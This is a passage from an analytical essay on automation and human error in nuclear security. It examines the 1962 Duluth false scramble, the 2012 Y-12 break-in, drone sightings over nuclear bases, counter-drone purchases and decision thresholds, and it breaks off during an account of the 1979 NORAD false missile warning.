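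The opposing argument is that early use under close supervision is how engineers find such faults. The Uran-9 trial supports this, since it exposed many problems with no reported shooting of the wrong person and led a ministry researcher to recommend a narrower role. Hawley also expects any new automated system to need a period of debugging, and thinks crews should build trust gradually through experience.

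Supervision is hard to sustain, though. The general who commissioned Hawley's research described a Patriot operator's day as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by a minute of panic. Supervisors tend to become less attentive after a long run without errors, so the danger can grow as a system ages.

Mature systems also make serious errors. In December 2024 the US cruiser Gettysburg fired at two American fighter jets over the Red Sea within about a minute, hitting one and missing the other. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that investigators blamed the captain's poor situational awareness and a team that could not help him regain it. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* describes a later case that many attributed to a Patriot. Other sources blamed a Kuwaiti fighter, so the case is weak evidence about automation.

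These cases suggest that the risk rises when an owner gives a system a new task, or relaxes supervision, before there is evidence that it is safe. They cannot show whether new systems have more accidents, because that would require error rates for new and old systems doing the same work. Horowitz and colleagues expect the states most worried about losing their second strike to be the most willing to accept risky automation. Those states would also have the least patience for a long period of supervised use.

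Supervised use reveals some faults more readily than others. Guards at a quiet nuclear site would soon see how a robot reacts to antelope, but probably not how it reacts to a saboteur. Staged intrusions can test that, and some should be held without telling the guards in advance. The Defense Science Board similarly recommended that Patriot crews train in confusing exercises with surprises they had not been briefed on.

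## Two misread alarms: Duluth in 1962 and Y-12 in 2012

Two incidents at American sites, neither of them a test, show what can happen when people react wrongly to an alarm. In 1962 an alarm at a fence in Duluth, Minnesota, reportedly sent nuclear-armed fighters in Wisconsin towards the runway. In 2012 guards at the Y-12 weapons plant in Tennessee responded so poorly to alarms that three protesters reached a store of bomb-grade uranium. Neither case involved a robot, but a robot's alarm would depend on the same kinds of wiring, control rooms and guards.

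### From a fence in Duluth to a runway in Wisconsin

The Duluth story comes from Scott Sagan's 1993 book *The Limits of Safety* (Princeton University Press). Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, found it through declassified documents and freedom of information requests, according to Racket's *The Duluth Bear That Could've Blown Up the World* (2021).

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and raised its alert level to DEFCON 3, the middle of a five-step scale that runs from peacetime to nuclear war. The Air Force dispersed 161 F-106 interceptors among airfields across the northern states. The aircraft could carry nuclear missiles with a yield of 1.5 kilotons, about a tenth of the Hiroshima bomb, to destroy whole formations of Soviet bombers. Each aircraft had one pilot, so nobody else on board could question a decision to fire. *The Air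 Defense Command in the Cuban Crisis*, an official history written by McMullen, Volan and colleagues soon after the events, dates the dispersal in the upper Midwest to 22 October. Crews at the temporary bases had therefore probably been there for only three days when the alarm sounded.

At about midnight on 25 October, a guard at Duluth's air-defence command centre saw an unidentified figure climbing the fence, shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm. The alarm automatically rang at other bases in the region, which was a reasonable precaution because saboteurs might attack several bases at once. The alarm should have put guards at those bases on the lookout for intruders.

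At Volk Field, an airfield in central Wisconsin, a wiring error set off the klaxon for takeoff instead of the sabotage alarm. The pilots knew there would be no practice alerts during the crisis, so they started their engines, believing that a Soviet attack had begun. Commanders presumably stopped the drills to prevent confusion, but this also removed the most likely innocent explanation for a klaxon.

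The figure on the fence was a bear. A commander at Volk Field called Duluth, learned that there was no attack, and drove onto the runway with lights flashing to stop the aircraft.

Popular versions often exaggerate by saying that the bear nearly started a nuclear war. The F-106s were there to defend American airspace, and they would have found no Soviet bombers to shoot at. Sagan told Racket that "many steps" would have separated a take-off from all-out war. Even so, pilots who believed that a war had started would have been flying at night with live nuclear weapons. One might have mistaken an American bomber for a Soviet one, or crashed with a warhead on board.

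### How well documented the story is

Tom Rivers, who had been a crew chief in the Duluth squadron, remembers the night differently. In 2008 he replied to bhenry (2007), who had asked whether anybody knew about the bear in *Duluth*, a discussion on a website for F-106 veterans.

| Detail | Usual account, based on Sagan | Rivers' recollection |
|---|---|---|
| Where the fighters were | Volk Field | Apparently Duluth |
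| Why the klaxon sounded | Faulty wiring | Somebody meant to alert the base police, but the take-off horn sounded |
| What stopped the aircraft | A commander driving onto the runway | An order by radio, with "no chase car" |
| Alert level | DEFCON 3 | DEFCON 2 |

Rivers writes that his usual aircraft was at Volk Field, but he seems to place the eight armed fighters he describes in the alert shelter at Duluth. If so, either crews at both bases heard a klaxon or one account names the wrong base. The pilot Dan Barry supports the Volk Field version. In a 2009 interview with the La Crosse Tribune, quoted by Racket, he described waiting on the tarmac there and almost expecting to see missiles arrive. Rivers was writing 45 years after the event and probably misremembered the alert level, since McMullen and colleagues' history puts the air-defence forces at DEFCON 3.

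The bear is the least well supported part of the story. Rivers heard about it "through the grapevine" a day or so later, and in his version the bear was in the fuel storage area. Another veteran in the discussion had served at a bomber base with fence sensors, where the intruder always turned out to be something like a deer, raccoon or large crow. He could not see why a bear would cause such a fuss and thought there had to be more to the story.

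Later retellings added mistakes. Perfect Duluth Day's *The Really Angry Bear Who Almost Upset the World* (2015) describes the interceptors as bombers about to leave for Russia and places the airfield in the far south-east of Wisconsin. NTI's *When a Bear Almost Set off WWIII*, a short account from an organisation that works on nuclear risks, repeats the version with the commander on the runway but adds no new witness.

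Sagan's documents and two airmen's memories support the account of a false order to scramble nuclear-armed fighters, so it very probably happened. The claim that faulty wiring caused the false order depends on Sagan's research. The bear and the dash onto the runway are less certain.

### Three protesters at Y-12

Y-12 processes and stores uranium for US nuclear weapons. One building there, the Highly Enriched Uranium Materials Facility, contained more than 100 tons of weapons-grade uranium, according to a member of Congress quoted in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *DOE's Nuclear Weapons Complex* (2013), the record of a September 2012 hearing. The most detailed public account of the break-in is the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach* (2012), which puts the plant's planned security spending that year at about $150 million.

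The break-in happened at around 4.20 a.m. on 28 July 2012, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *DOE Management and Oversight of Its Nuclear Weapons Complex* (2013), the record of a second hearing. Oak Ridge Today (2012) names the protesters as Megan Rice, Michael Walli and Greg Boertje-Obed. Rice was an 82-year-old nun.

They first got past a boundary fence with no sensors, on a ridge. They then cut through three fences around the uranium building, where there were sensors and cameras, and set off several alarms. Daniel Poneman, the deputy energy secretary, told Congress that guards should have responded within a minute or two. The Inspector General, Gregory Friedman, would not say in public how long they actually took.

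A fixed camera covering the place where the protesters got in had been out of order for about six months. An officer posted inside the building, next to that spot, used a movable camera instead. The rules allowed this only if the camera was locked in position, because an intruder can see where a moving camera is pointing and avoid it. The camera showed the protesters breaking in, but the officer did not notice them. Another officer silenced an alarm without looking outside.

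The protesters painted slogans on the building, splashed blood on it and beat the wall with a hammer. Guards heard the hammering and assumed it came from maintenance workers, who they said often arrived in the dark without warning. NNSA, which owns the plant, questioned this explanation, and the inspectors could not settle the disagreement.

The first officer to arrive stayed in the patrol vehicle to answer a phone call, and noticed the protesters only when they walked up to surrender. The officer didn't draw a weapon and let them wander about and take things out of their backpacks. A supervisor then arrived and took control, and a lieutenant locked down the whole protected area.

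In the IAEA's terms, the sensors worked but the assessment failed. A government review in May 2012 had found that the systems were highly likely to detect intruders, but it covered only the alarms.

### Nuisance alarms and broken cameras

Friedman told Congress that squirrels and other animals caused a "huge number of false alarms" and that the guards had become numb to them. The exact rate is not public. One congresswoman mentioned 200 false alarms but did not say over what period.

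The broken cameras also made each alarm slower to check. Schneier's *Human and Technology Failures in Nuclear Facilities* quotes an article reporting that 20% of the cameras were not working that night. A guard with working cameras could have dismissed a squirrel in seconds. Officers could also practically have checked every alarm in person if there had been fewer nuisance alarms.

Many of the repairs could have been quick. An official told the September 2012 hearing that one of two failed cameras took 24 hours to fix and the other needed only a circuit breaker reset. The Pantex weapons plant in Texas had classified its cameras as critical equipment, but Y-12 had not, so repairs there could wait. Routine tests checked only that a device was sending a signal, so they missed a broken feature that would probably have revealed the protesters as soon as they entered the fenced zone. Nobody knew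 how long it had been broken.

The plant covered such gaps with "compensatory measures", which usually meant sending an officer to look. These were supposed to be temporary, but some had in effect become permanent. The guard contractor had ended nightly patrols inside the plant and reduced others because of budget cuts. Officers often learned that a camera was broken only when they tried to use it.

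The backlog of repairs grew partly because managers at Y-12 had moved maintenance staff to install a new alarm system, according to ExchangeMonitor's *HSS Report Reveals Details About Y-12 Security Breach* (2014), which describes an internal Energy Department review. NNSA headquarters told the inspectors that new technology was one of the main reasons for cutting the security budget. The plant was therefore losing patrols because of technology that was not all working yet, while its older equipment was breaking down.

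Federal officials received a daily list of faulty equipment, but they told the inspectors that they could not make the contractor repair it while compensatory measures were in place. They also relied heavily on the contractors' assessments of their own work, and NNSA regarded Y-12 as one of its better sites.

### Consequences and reforms

NNSA suspended nuclear operations at the plant and announced their return two and a half weeks later. Two senior contractor managers retired within 12 days of the break-in. POGO, a group that monitors the US government, objected in *Guard Scapegoated in the Y-12 Security Debacle* that only one guard lost his job while other employees retired or moved to different posts. The complaint is fair, because decisions about repairs, patrols and oversight were made far above a guard's level.

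Before the break-in, B&W Y-12 managed the alarms and cameras while another contractor employed the guards. NNSA then gave B&W Y-12 both jobs, and the company hired more than 550 of the existing guards. The guard contractor cancelled plans to cut 70 jobs. *Y-12 security update outlines improvements since July 28 intrusion* (Huotari, 2013) reported that by May 2013 the plant had replaced all the cameras along the sensor fences, cleared the backlog of critical repairs and set a 24-hour standard for future ones. The plant also announced a "significant reduction" in false and nuisance alarms, but its update gave no figures.

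Other reports raise doubts about how much the guards and managers had changed. According to a later report by the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General, an inspector on a follow-up inspection found a copy of the next day's guard test in a patrol vehicle. In June 2013 an unauthorized motorist said that guards had waved her through the main gate, and the plant suspended three officers and a supervisor. POGO's *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades* reports that the Inspector General also found that Y-12 had spent more than $50 million on security upgrades without a comprehensive way to manage and integrate its systems.

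Representative Diana DeGette told the second hearing that every few years NNSA responded forcefully to an incident, the rules were relaxed after a quiet period, and another incident followed. Y-12's history fits this description. Inspectors found serious problems there in 2008 and the plant dealt with them in 2009, but the head of the inspection office told Congress that the improvements had deteriorated by 2011.

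### Normal accidents and high reliability

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of research on the Three Mile Island reactor accident, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that a system with complex interactions and tight coupling will eventually have a serious accident, however carefully people run it. Interactions are complex if parts of the system can affect one another in ways that its designers did not plan and its operators cannot easily see. Coupling is tight if one step follows another so quickly that people have little chance to intervene. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they result from how the system is built, even if they are rare. Adding safety devices can make matters worse, since each device creates new connections that can fail.

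Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, were more optimistic. They studied organisations such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which do dangerous, complicated work with few serious accidents. They attributed this to leaders who put safety first, backup equipment and staff, constant training, and junior staff who are free to stop an operation when they see a problem. Sagan compared the two theories with the history of US nuclear weapons and concluded that Perrow's fitted better.

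The Duluth incident is an example of a complex interaction. The wiring mistake at Volk Field had no effect until a sabotage alarm arrived from another state, and nobody at the fence in Duluth could have known about it. Sending an alarm to more bases makes it more likely to reach one with such a fault. Suppose each base independently has a 1% chance of a hidden fault that turns a sabotage alarm into an order to take off. If the alarm goes to 20 bases, the chance that at least one gets the wrong order is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

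However, the system was loosely coupled enough for somebody to stop it. The aircraft needed time to start and taxi, and a commander used that time to check with Duluth. It is unclear from the published accounts whether checking was an established procedure that the crews had practised. If it was, the incident supports the Berkeley researchers. If the commander just happened to think of it, the fighters stayed on the ground partly by luck.

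Perrow's theory explains Y-12 less well. The protesters had to cut through several fences, and the guards had several chances to stop them. Officials also received a daily list of broken equipment, so the most important faults were not hidden. Y-12 looks more like an organisation that had lost the habits the Berkeley researchers recommend.

But those researchers' theory would have been hard to use in advance. In early 2012 Y-12 had a large budget, several layers of protection and excellent ratings, so an outsider would probably have judged it highly reliable. A theory that can be used to identify an unreliable organisation only after it fails is of little help in deciding how far to trust a guard force.

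Perrow's warning about safety devices does apply to Y-12, because each layer of protection became a reason to neglect another. Officials tolerated a broken camera because an officer could go and look, and NNSA planned for smaller security budgets because of new technology. Counting the layers would have overstated how safe the uranium was.

### What a guard robot would have changed

At Duluth, a robot with a thermal camera could have given the guard a better look at the fence before the alarm went out. But it would have helped only if its software recognised a climbing bear, an unusual sight that might be missing from its training images. The Nevada robot mistook antelope for people, and a bear standing upright against a fence looks much more like a person than an antelope does. If the robot had labelled the bear "human" with high confidence, it would have reinforced the guard's mistake.

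Replacing the guard with a robot would also not have fixed the faulty wiring at Volk Field. If the robot had been able to set off the regional alarm by itself, it might have triggered the wrong klaxon there much more often than a human guard would. Such a robot could have just met the US military's limit of one false or nuisance alarm per shift and still sent the whole region a false sabotage alarm every night.

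A robot would have been more useful at Y-12 than at Duluth. It could have driven to where the alarms were sounding and sent back pictures, which the broken camera could not do. Software that marked the three people on the screen might also have alerted the officer who missed them. This is a good reason to use robots to check alarms from fixed sensors. A robot that patrolled and raised its own alarms would have helped less, because the guards were already ignoring alarms.

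Even a robot used only for checking would have had drawbacks. Intruders can watch where it goes, just as they can with a movable camera. The same overstretched technicians would have had to maintain it. Managers could also have treated it as another compensatory measure and left the fixed camera broken for even longer.

Arming the robot could have made the outcome much worse. Friedman told Congress that sharpshooters at the site said they might have shot the protesters if they had seen them clearly. A robot could have provided that clear view without showing what was in their backpacks. Guards would have had good reason to fear explosives, but the protesters were unarmed and one had brought a Bible.

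In both cases, the system's connections to other sites would have mattered more to nuclear forces than the robot's camera. At Y-12 the guards' mistakes left uranium exposed, but nothing suggests that their alarms reached missile or bomber crews. The Duluth alarm went to other bases automatically, before anybody had identified the intruder. If the system had required a person to confirm the cause first, a bear could not have set off the klaxon at Volk Field. In a real attack on several bases, however, that requirement would have delayed the warning to the others.

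Separate circuits would avoid most of that delay. Guards at other bases could receive an unconfirmed alarm immediately, as long as no fault in the wiring or software could turn it into an order to aircrews or missile crews. In a crisis, though, if ten bases reported a sabotage alarm, a headquarters might still conclude that all ten were under attack, when they were only passing on one alarm from Duluth. The message would need to include where the alarm started and whether anyone had seen the intruder.

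## Drones over nuclear bases and the automated defences against them

Small drones make fences much less useful because they can fly over them. An intruder on foot has to cut through or climb each fence, which gives guards time to react. A drone flying at 60 kilometres per hour covers a kilometre a minute. Guards who need a minute to assess an alarm and eight minutes to arrive would have to detect the drone nine kilometres away, often over farmland or a village where hobbyists may fly legally.

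Small objects in the sky are also hard to identify. The United States has more than 1.7 million registered drones, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026). Even professional witnesses make mistakes. In June 2026 the pilot of an airliner approaching New York told the tower that a drone had hit it just above the cockpit. Skores and Muntean (2026), in *Preliminary investigation finds no sign JetBlue plane landing at JFK hit a drone*, report that investigators found no damage and no evidence of a drone at that place and time. Other supposed strikes turned out to be birds or mechanical faults. But drones do sometimes hit aircraft. In January 2025 a civilian drone punched a hole in the wing of an aircraft fighting the Los Angeles wildfires.

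### Operation Spiderweb

On 1 June 2025 the Security Service of Ukraine attacked the bases of Russia's long-range bombers with small drones. Russia uses these bombers to fire conventional missiles at Ukrainian cities, but they are also part of its nuclear forces. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025), an analysis by a defence intelligence company, describes how Ukraine smuggled the drones into Russia and took them by truck to places near the airfields. The planning took 18 months. Ukraine targeted five bases, but the attack on one failed because the munitions exploded on the way there.

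The damage is disputed. The Security Service of Ukraine reported 41 aircraft hit, most of them beyond repair (*SSU releases unique footage of special operation ‘Spider Web’*), but a year later it reported 41 destroyed (*June 1, 2025*). Janes matched video from the drones to satellite pictures and counted 12 aircraft destroyed (11 of them bombers), two damaged and eight possibly damaged. The Janes count is more reliable because it identifies the type and condition of each aircraft, though it may miss damage that cameras cannot see.

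The role of artificial intelligence is less clear than the damage. The Ukrainian service said the drones combined AI with manual control. It said some drones used AI to continue along a planned route after losing their signal, and their warheads activated automatically when they reached a specific target. Janes notes that the control software could fly a drone to preset points, and thinks operators probably steered by hand near the aircraft.

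A drone can follow preset points without being able to recognise a bomber. Ukraine has not made clear whether any drone did recognise one, or how many finished the flight without a pilot. Operation Spiderweb shows that small drones can destroy nuclear-capable bombers on the ground, but it is poor evidence that software can choose which aircraft to hit.

### Sightings at European bases

Kleine-Brogel is a Belgian air base that probably stores US nuclear bombs. On the night of 1–2 November 2025, the authorities received three reports of large drones flying high above it. According to Silk (2025), in *Belgium*, the defence minister, Theo Francken, said the drones were clearly targeting the base. Guards used a jammer without success, and a helicopter and police cars chased an object but lost it. The failed jamming is ambiguous evidence, because a jammer also has no effect when there is no drone.

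No public evidence confirms that there was a drone. Within weeks, the Dutch newspaper Trouw found that drone alerts in Belgium were often false alarms (Rostampour, *Drone Incursions in Belgium Spark Probes, NATO-EU Response*, 2025). In April 2026, the Belgian television programme Pano examined the whole wave of sightings. It found no confirmed hostile drone, and prosecutors had reached no firm conclusions in 29 files covering about 40 incidents (sUAS News, *Pano Investigation*, 2026). Francken had given a newspaper a video of what he said was a large drone over Brussels airport, but it showed a police helicopter. A drone expert quoted in TVvisie's *'VRT NWS Pano' onderzoekt* (2026) said that nobody had produced concrete proof of a drone in any of the cases.

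The record is more mixed at Volkel, a Dutch base that also stores US bombs. Omroep Brabant's *Defensie zwijgt over drones boven Brabantse vliegbases* (2026) reports that on 21 November 2025 soldiers there fired without success at what they took to be as many as ten drones. The military police later found no drones and no suspect. But Omroep Brabant's *Onderzoek naar drones boven vliegbases Volkel en Eindhoven 'loopt dood'* reports that cameras filmed two drones near the base in early December and that police later seized another from a pilot just outside the grounds, so Volkel's guards can't dismiss every report as a mistake.

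Île Longue, in Brittany, is the base for France's nuclear-armed submarines. At least five drones flew over it in December 2025, according to European Pravda's *Russia steps up surveillance of European military and nuclear sites* (2026), which summarises a report from the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London research institute. No physical evidence of the drones appears to have been made public.

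In the IISS report *Russia's UAV Campaign Over Europe*, Edwards, Fox O'Loughlin and Bearn (2026) collect 144 drone incidents and judge it highly likely that the Kremlin was running a campaign. They link some of the flights to ships in the "shadow fleet" that Russia uses to avoid sanctions. Specialists at the website Dronewatch replied that the case was mainly a set of coincidences in time and place. They objected that investigators never obtained wreckage, video or intercepted control signals, according to The Insider's *IISS report linking Russia's "shadow fleet" to drones in Europe*.

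The objection is serious. If a suspicious ship were within range of a base on 30% of nights, about 43 of 144 sightings would have a ship nearby even if every sighting was of a star or a helicopter. The coincidences suggest a link only if ships are nearby more often on nights with sightings than on other nights. Denmark's experience is another reason for caution. French authorities seized a tanker that they suspected of helping to launch drones over Denmark in September 2025. After a nine-month investigation, Danish police had no proof that the objects that shut Copenhagen airport that month were drones, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Danish police find no proof of drones* (2026).

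Russia could still be responsible for some of the flights, though it denied involvement in Belgium. The Dutch defence ministry released an internal note describing larger drones than it had previously known of. It is withholding other details because they might reveal weak points in its defences. This secrecy is reasonable, but it means outsiders can't tell whether the ministry has good evidence.

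The reports still led Belgium to make emergency purchases worth €50 million, the two main airports around Brussels to close for a time, and France, Germany and the United Kingdom to send experts and equipment.

### Barksdale and Lakenheath

Drones almost certainly flew over Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana in March 2026. The base has B-52 bombers and is important to the command of US nuclear forces. According to Air Force Global Strike Command's *FACT CHECK*, the base's leaders ordered everyone to take shelter on 9 March and lifted the order that morning. The document also confirms several incursions that week.

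According to a confidential briefing reported by Margolin and Katersky (2026) in *'Multiple waves' of unauthorized drones recently spotted*, guards saw waves of 12 to 15 drones for about four hours a day on all but two days between 9 and 15 March. The briefing's analysts thought the drones were custom built and that the operators might be testing how the base would respond. The flights forced the base to shut its flight line, where aircraft park and prepare to fly, but Global Strike Command said publicly that operations continued "unabated".

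The evidence is better than at Kleine-Brogel because the Air Force confirmed the drones on the record, and the briefing describes their radio signals as well as what guards saw. But nobody outside the government has been able to check the signals. Neither account names an operator or mentions a captured drone.

People reported seeing drones at Lakenheath, a base in eastern England that the US Air Force uses, in November 2024. The IISS says that US nuclear weapons arrived there the following July. Stassis (2026) reports in *US forces respond to unauthorized drone activity at RAF Lakenheath* that American guards responded to more unauthorised drone activity at the base in November 2026. It is too soon to treat this as a confirmed drone sighting, because inquiries into similar reports in Europe have often found nothing.

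### From detection to jamming

A counter-drone system has to detect an object, work out what it is and give guards a way to stop it. Global Strike Command is buying one called Titan from the American company AeroVironment. Titan relies mainly on radio receivers, which pick up signals between a drone and its controller. A radar adds the object's position and speed, but it can also detect birds. A camera can then turn towards the object and show it to a guard, if the weather allows.

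Fusion software, like Sandia's at the fence, combines the signals, echoes and images into a single track, and classification software then labels it. Learned classifiers have trouble with small drones, particularly against buildings and trees, so it helps when different sensors agree.

A calculation with invented numbers shows the value of combining sensors. Suppose the odds are initially 10,000 to one against a moving object near the base being a drone. A drone is ten times as likely as other objects to produce the radar track, 50 times as likely to produce the radio signal, and 20 times as likely to produce the camera picture. If the sensors' errors are independent, the guard can multiply these figures to get 10 × 50 × 20 = 10,000, which makes the odds even. With the radar alone, they would still be 1,000 to one against.

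Correctly identifying an object as a drone does not establish its purpose, because no sensor measures intent, and better sensor fusion will not change that. If there is a 50% chance that the object is a drone, and one in 1,000 drones near the base is part of an attack, the chance that the object is attacking is 0.05%.

Guards can jam a drone's radio link or satellite navigation, disable it with lasers or microwaves, or ram it with a small interceptor drone. Systems that fire bullets are more common on battlefields than inside the United States. The US Army's *Joint Interagency Task Force announces first Replicator 2 purchase* describes a system that catches the drone in a net and tows it away. A net is safer for people below and leaves investigators with an intact drone to examine, which they lack in most of the European cases.

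A guard with a handheld jammer decides when to use it, but it is harder to establish who decides with larger systems. AeroVironment's *AV’s Titan™ Selected by JIATF-401 for $80.5 m Award* says that Titan "detects, identifies, tracks, defeats and reports" drones, but this description leaves unclear whether a person must approve the "defeats" step. In *Joint Interagency Task Force 401 awards $500 million counter-UAS contract*, Scher (2026) announced a US military contract worth up to $500 million that includes "artificial intelligence-enabled" interceptors. It is similarly unclear who decides when to use these, because the phrase could mean only that an interceptor steers itself towards a target that a person has chosen.

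The Pentagon also plans to link sensors and weapons at different bases through shared software called Lattice, according to the Department of War's *Joint Interagency Task Force Awards Critical Counter-UAS Contract*. If agencies enter their own drone flights, guards could immediately see that those drones are friendly. But a false track could appear on screens at many bases, much as the sabotage alarm from Duluth rang across a region.

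### What has been bought, and how well it works

The Titan order, announced in July 2026, is the largest of these purchases for nuclear bases. It covers two versions of Titan, plus cameras and radars. Defense Daily's *AV’s New C-UAS Deal Begins With $80 Million Titan Order* confirms that it is the first order under AeroVironment's own $500 million contract, separate from the interceptor contract. AeroVironment did not name the bases that will receive the equipment.

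Minot, a North Dakota base with both missiles and bombers, has sought handheld drone jammers, but no resulting contract award appears to have been published. The US Air Force's *91st SFG Dronebuster* (2026) requested ten for the missile guards, with an option on seven more and a one-day course for up to ten students. The jammers block radio links and satellite navigation. Two weeks later, the US Air Force's *5th SFS Dronebuster* (2026) requested the same model for another guard unit at Minot. Unmanned Airspace's *Dronebuster sought for Minot Air Force Base* (2026) describes it as the only handheld jammer of its kind that the military has authorised. Both notices said that funding was not yet available. By contrast, the Department of Defense's *Drone Jammer* (2026) records a completed purchase for Whiteman, a bomber base in Missouri.

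| 2026 | For | Equipment | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Northern Command and Strategic Command | 210 rifle sights that track drones, and one Titan system; $6.1 million | Awarded |
| March | Whiteman | DroneShield jammer; $169,920 | Awarded |
| June | Minot missile guards | Ten handheld jammers, seven more optional | Requested without funds |
| July | Second Minot guard unit | Handheld jammers | Requested without funds |
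| July | Global Strike Command | Titan systems, cameras and radars; $80.5 million | Ordered |

No independent test results for Titan at a nuclear base seem to be public. AeroVironment calls its products "proven" but gives no detection or false-alarm rate. In Sandia's trials of other equipment, the best combination missed about one drone in eight, so a combined system cannot be assumed to catch every drone.

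TechRadar's *US Air Force buys banned DJI drones for nuclear missile training* reports that F.E. Warren, the missile base in Wyoming, wants common Chinese hobby drones for counter-drone drills because the Air Force considers them the most likely real threat. These drills may produce more useful figures, since they could show how often guards detect a drone. They would be less useful for measuring false alarms unless the guards also faced birds, balloons and friendly aircraft without knowing which was which.

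### Acting wrongly and failing to act

In late February 2026 the US military used a laser to shoot down a "seemingly threatening" drone near Fort Hancock, Texas. The drone belonged to Customs and Border Protection, the US border agency. CBS News' *Military laser misfire downs CBP drone in West Texas* reports that the agency had not told the Pentagon about the flight, and that the same type of laser had recently targeted a party balloon mistaken for a drug cartel's drone. In that earlier case, the border agency fired the laser, and aviation officials closed the airspace over El Paso for a few hours.

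According to a joint statement quoted in *Military shoots down Customs and Border Protection drone with a laser* (Slayton, 2026), the military was using its legal authority to act against drones when it shot this one down. A person therefore almost certainly approved the shot. This approval did not prevent the mistake, because the person did not know that Customs and Border Protection was flying the drone. A list of planned flights would probably have helped more than a better camera.

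The opposite mistake, taking a hostile drone for a friendly one, can be deadly. In January 2024 a drone killed American troops at Tower 22, a US outpost in Jordan. Early reports suggested that the defenders might have mistaken it for a returning American drone (Baldor and Madhani, 2024, *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly*). If those reports were right, a rule against firing on anything that resembled a friendly drone would have saved the border agency's aircraft but made the deaths at Tower 22 more likely.

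How certain a guard should be before acting depends on the harm each kind of error would do. Let p be the probability that an object is attacking, M the harm from missing an attack, and W the harm from acting against something harmless. Acting is better when pM > (1 − p)W, or equivalently when p > W/(W + M).

If a missed attack is 1,000 times as harmful as shooting down an innocent drone, the guard should shoot when p is above about 0.1%. The object in the earlier example, at 0.05%, is below that threshold. If a net does only a tenth as much harm when the guard is wrong, the threshold drops to about 0.01%, so the guard should use the net on that object. But if the object might be a light aircraft with people on board, shooting it down could be as bad as missing an attack, which would raise the threshold to 50%. This is a good argument for giving bases nets and other less harmful options,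 provided they work quickly enough.

Published figures rarely count both the drones a defence missed and the harmless objects it targeted by mistake. In September 2026, US military officials said that a laser on the US-Mexico border had brought down 11 drones in under two weeks and that drone activity had fallen by 75%, according to CBS News' *Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75% after U.S. uses laser weapon* (2026). Those figures would be more convincing with a count of the harmless objects the laser targeted.

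### Could a drone look like the start of a nuclear attack?

A crisis is dangerous because it can raise an officer's estimate of the chance of an attack above the threshold for shooting, even when the display shows nothing new. If the officer comes to believe that one drone in 100 is attacking, instead of one in 1,000, the estimated chance that the object in the example is attacking rises from 0.05% to 0.5%, which is high enough to justify shooting under the threshold calculation.

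The larger fear is that an officer would read the drone as the start of a disarming strike, an attack meant to destroy a state's nuclear weapons before it can use them. This fear has become more reasonable because Ukraine struck several bomber bases in a single operation, Spiderweb. It is also hard to establish who sent a small drone. Radar and satellites can trace a long-range missile back towards the country that launched it, but a drone that takes off from a nearby field could belong to a foreign intelligence service, a criminal or a teenager.

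Small drones alone could not disarm the United States or Russia. They can wreck bombers parked in the open, but they are very unlikely to destroy missiles in hardened silos and can't reach submarines hidden at sea. Officers who saw drones over one base, with no missile warning, would have good reason to suspect spying or mischief first. The worry is greater when a state keeps only a few weapons at a few bases, or when drones appear over command centres while other warnings are coming in.

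The responses have been restrained. Barksdale sheltered its staff, closed the flight line and handed the matter to federal investigators. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the suspected cause was criminal activity, even though the war with Iran had heightened fears of an attack. Belgian ministers talked about spying and Russian pressure, and Belgium's allies sent counter-drone equipment. No public account links any of these sightings to a change in nuclear alert levels, though governments do not always reveal such changes.

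Russia did not respond to Spiderweb with nuclear weapons either, although it lost part of its bomber force. This is only partly reassuring, because Ukraine claimed the attack openly, the two countries were already at war, and Ukraine has no nuclear weapons to follow up with. An unclaimed attack on American bombers during a confrontation with Russia would be much harder to interpret, and no incident so far resembles that.

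## False missile warnings, and machine learning in early warning

A report of drones over a bomber base would look far more serious if a missile warning arrived at the same time, but missile warnings can be false too. In 1979 and 1980, American computers displayed Soviet attacks that did not exist, and in 1983 a Soviet satellite system falsely reported American missiles. People caught the error each time, and how they did so is a good guide to what machine learning could safely do in early warning.

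### From a rocket's heat to a conference call

An infrared satellite detects the heat of a burning rocket motor, and a radar later tracks the missile itself. The two rely on different physics, so sunlight that causes a false alarm in a satellite should not cause one in a radar. Specialists call this cross-check "dual phenomenology".

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by the US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), describes the sequence that the United States expected in a Soviet attack. Satellites would detect the launches almost at once. Coastal radars would pick up missiles from submarines within minutes, and northern radars would pick up land-based missiles several minutes after that. A land-based missile would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and a submarine's missile could take much less. Detecting the attack, checking the warning and sending orders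 would each use some of that time, leaving leaders less time to think. Chatham House estimates that there were eight to 15 minutes for checks during the Soviet alarm of 1983.

NORAD, the joint US and Canadian warning command, analysed the data inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. It sent the results to the Pentagon's command centre, a reserve centre in Maryland, and Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. If something looked suspicious, duty officers at the four posts held a Missile Display Conference by telephone. A Threat Assessment Conference brought in more senior officers and could set off protective steps, such as launching airborne command posts. The last stage, a Missile Attack Conference, would have included the president.

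Between January 1979 and June 1980, duty officers held 3,703 routine display conferences, nearly seven a day, and another 147 about possible threats to North America. Only four alarms in 1979 and 1980 led to a Threat Assessment Conference, and none led to a Missile Attack Conference. A rocket body falling out of orbit caused one of these alarms, and four missiles that the Soviet Union launched in a training exercise caused another. The other two began in the warning system's own computers.

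### Exercise data on live screens, November 1979

In November 1979 NORAD planned to test new warning software by simulating a third world war on a backup system. The test used hundreds of artificial launch messages, according to the U.S. Space Force. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) explains that some of the test data got into the live computers by mistake on 9 November. Screens showed 1,400 incoming Soviet missiles, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified documents.

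This false alarm was much harder to dismiss than an ordinary glitch because it came from a simulation designed to be convincing. Wright (2015) points out in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that the display matched an all-out attack on American command centres, bombers and missiles.

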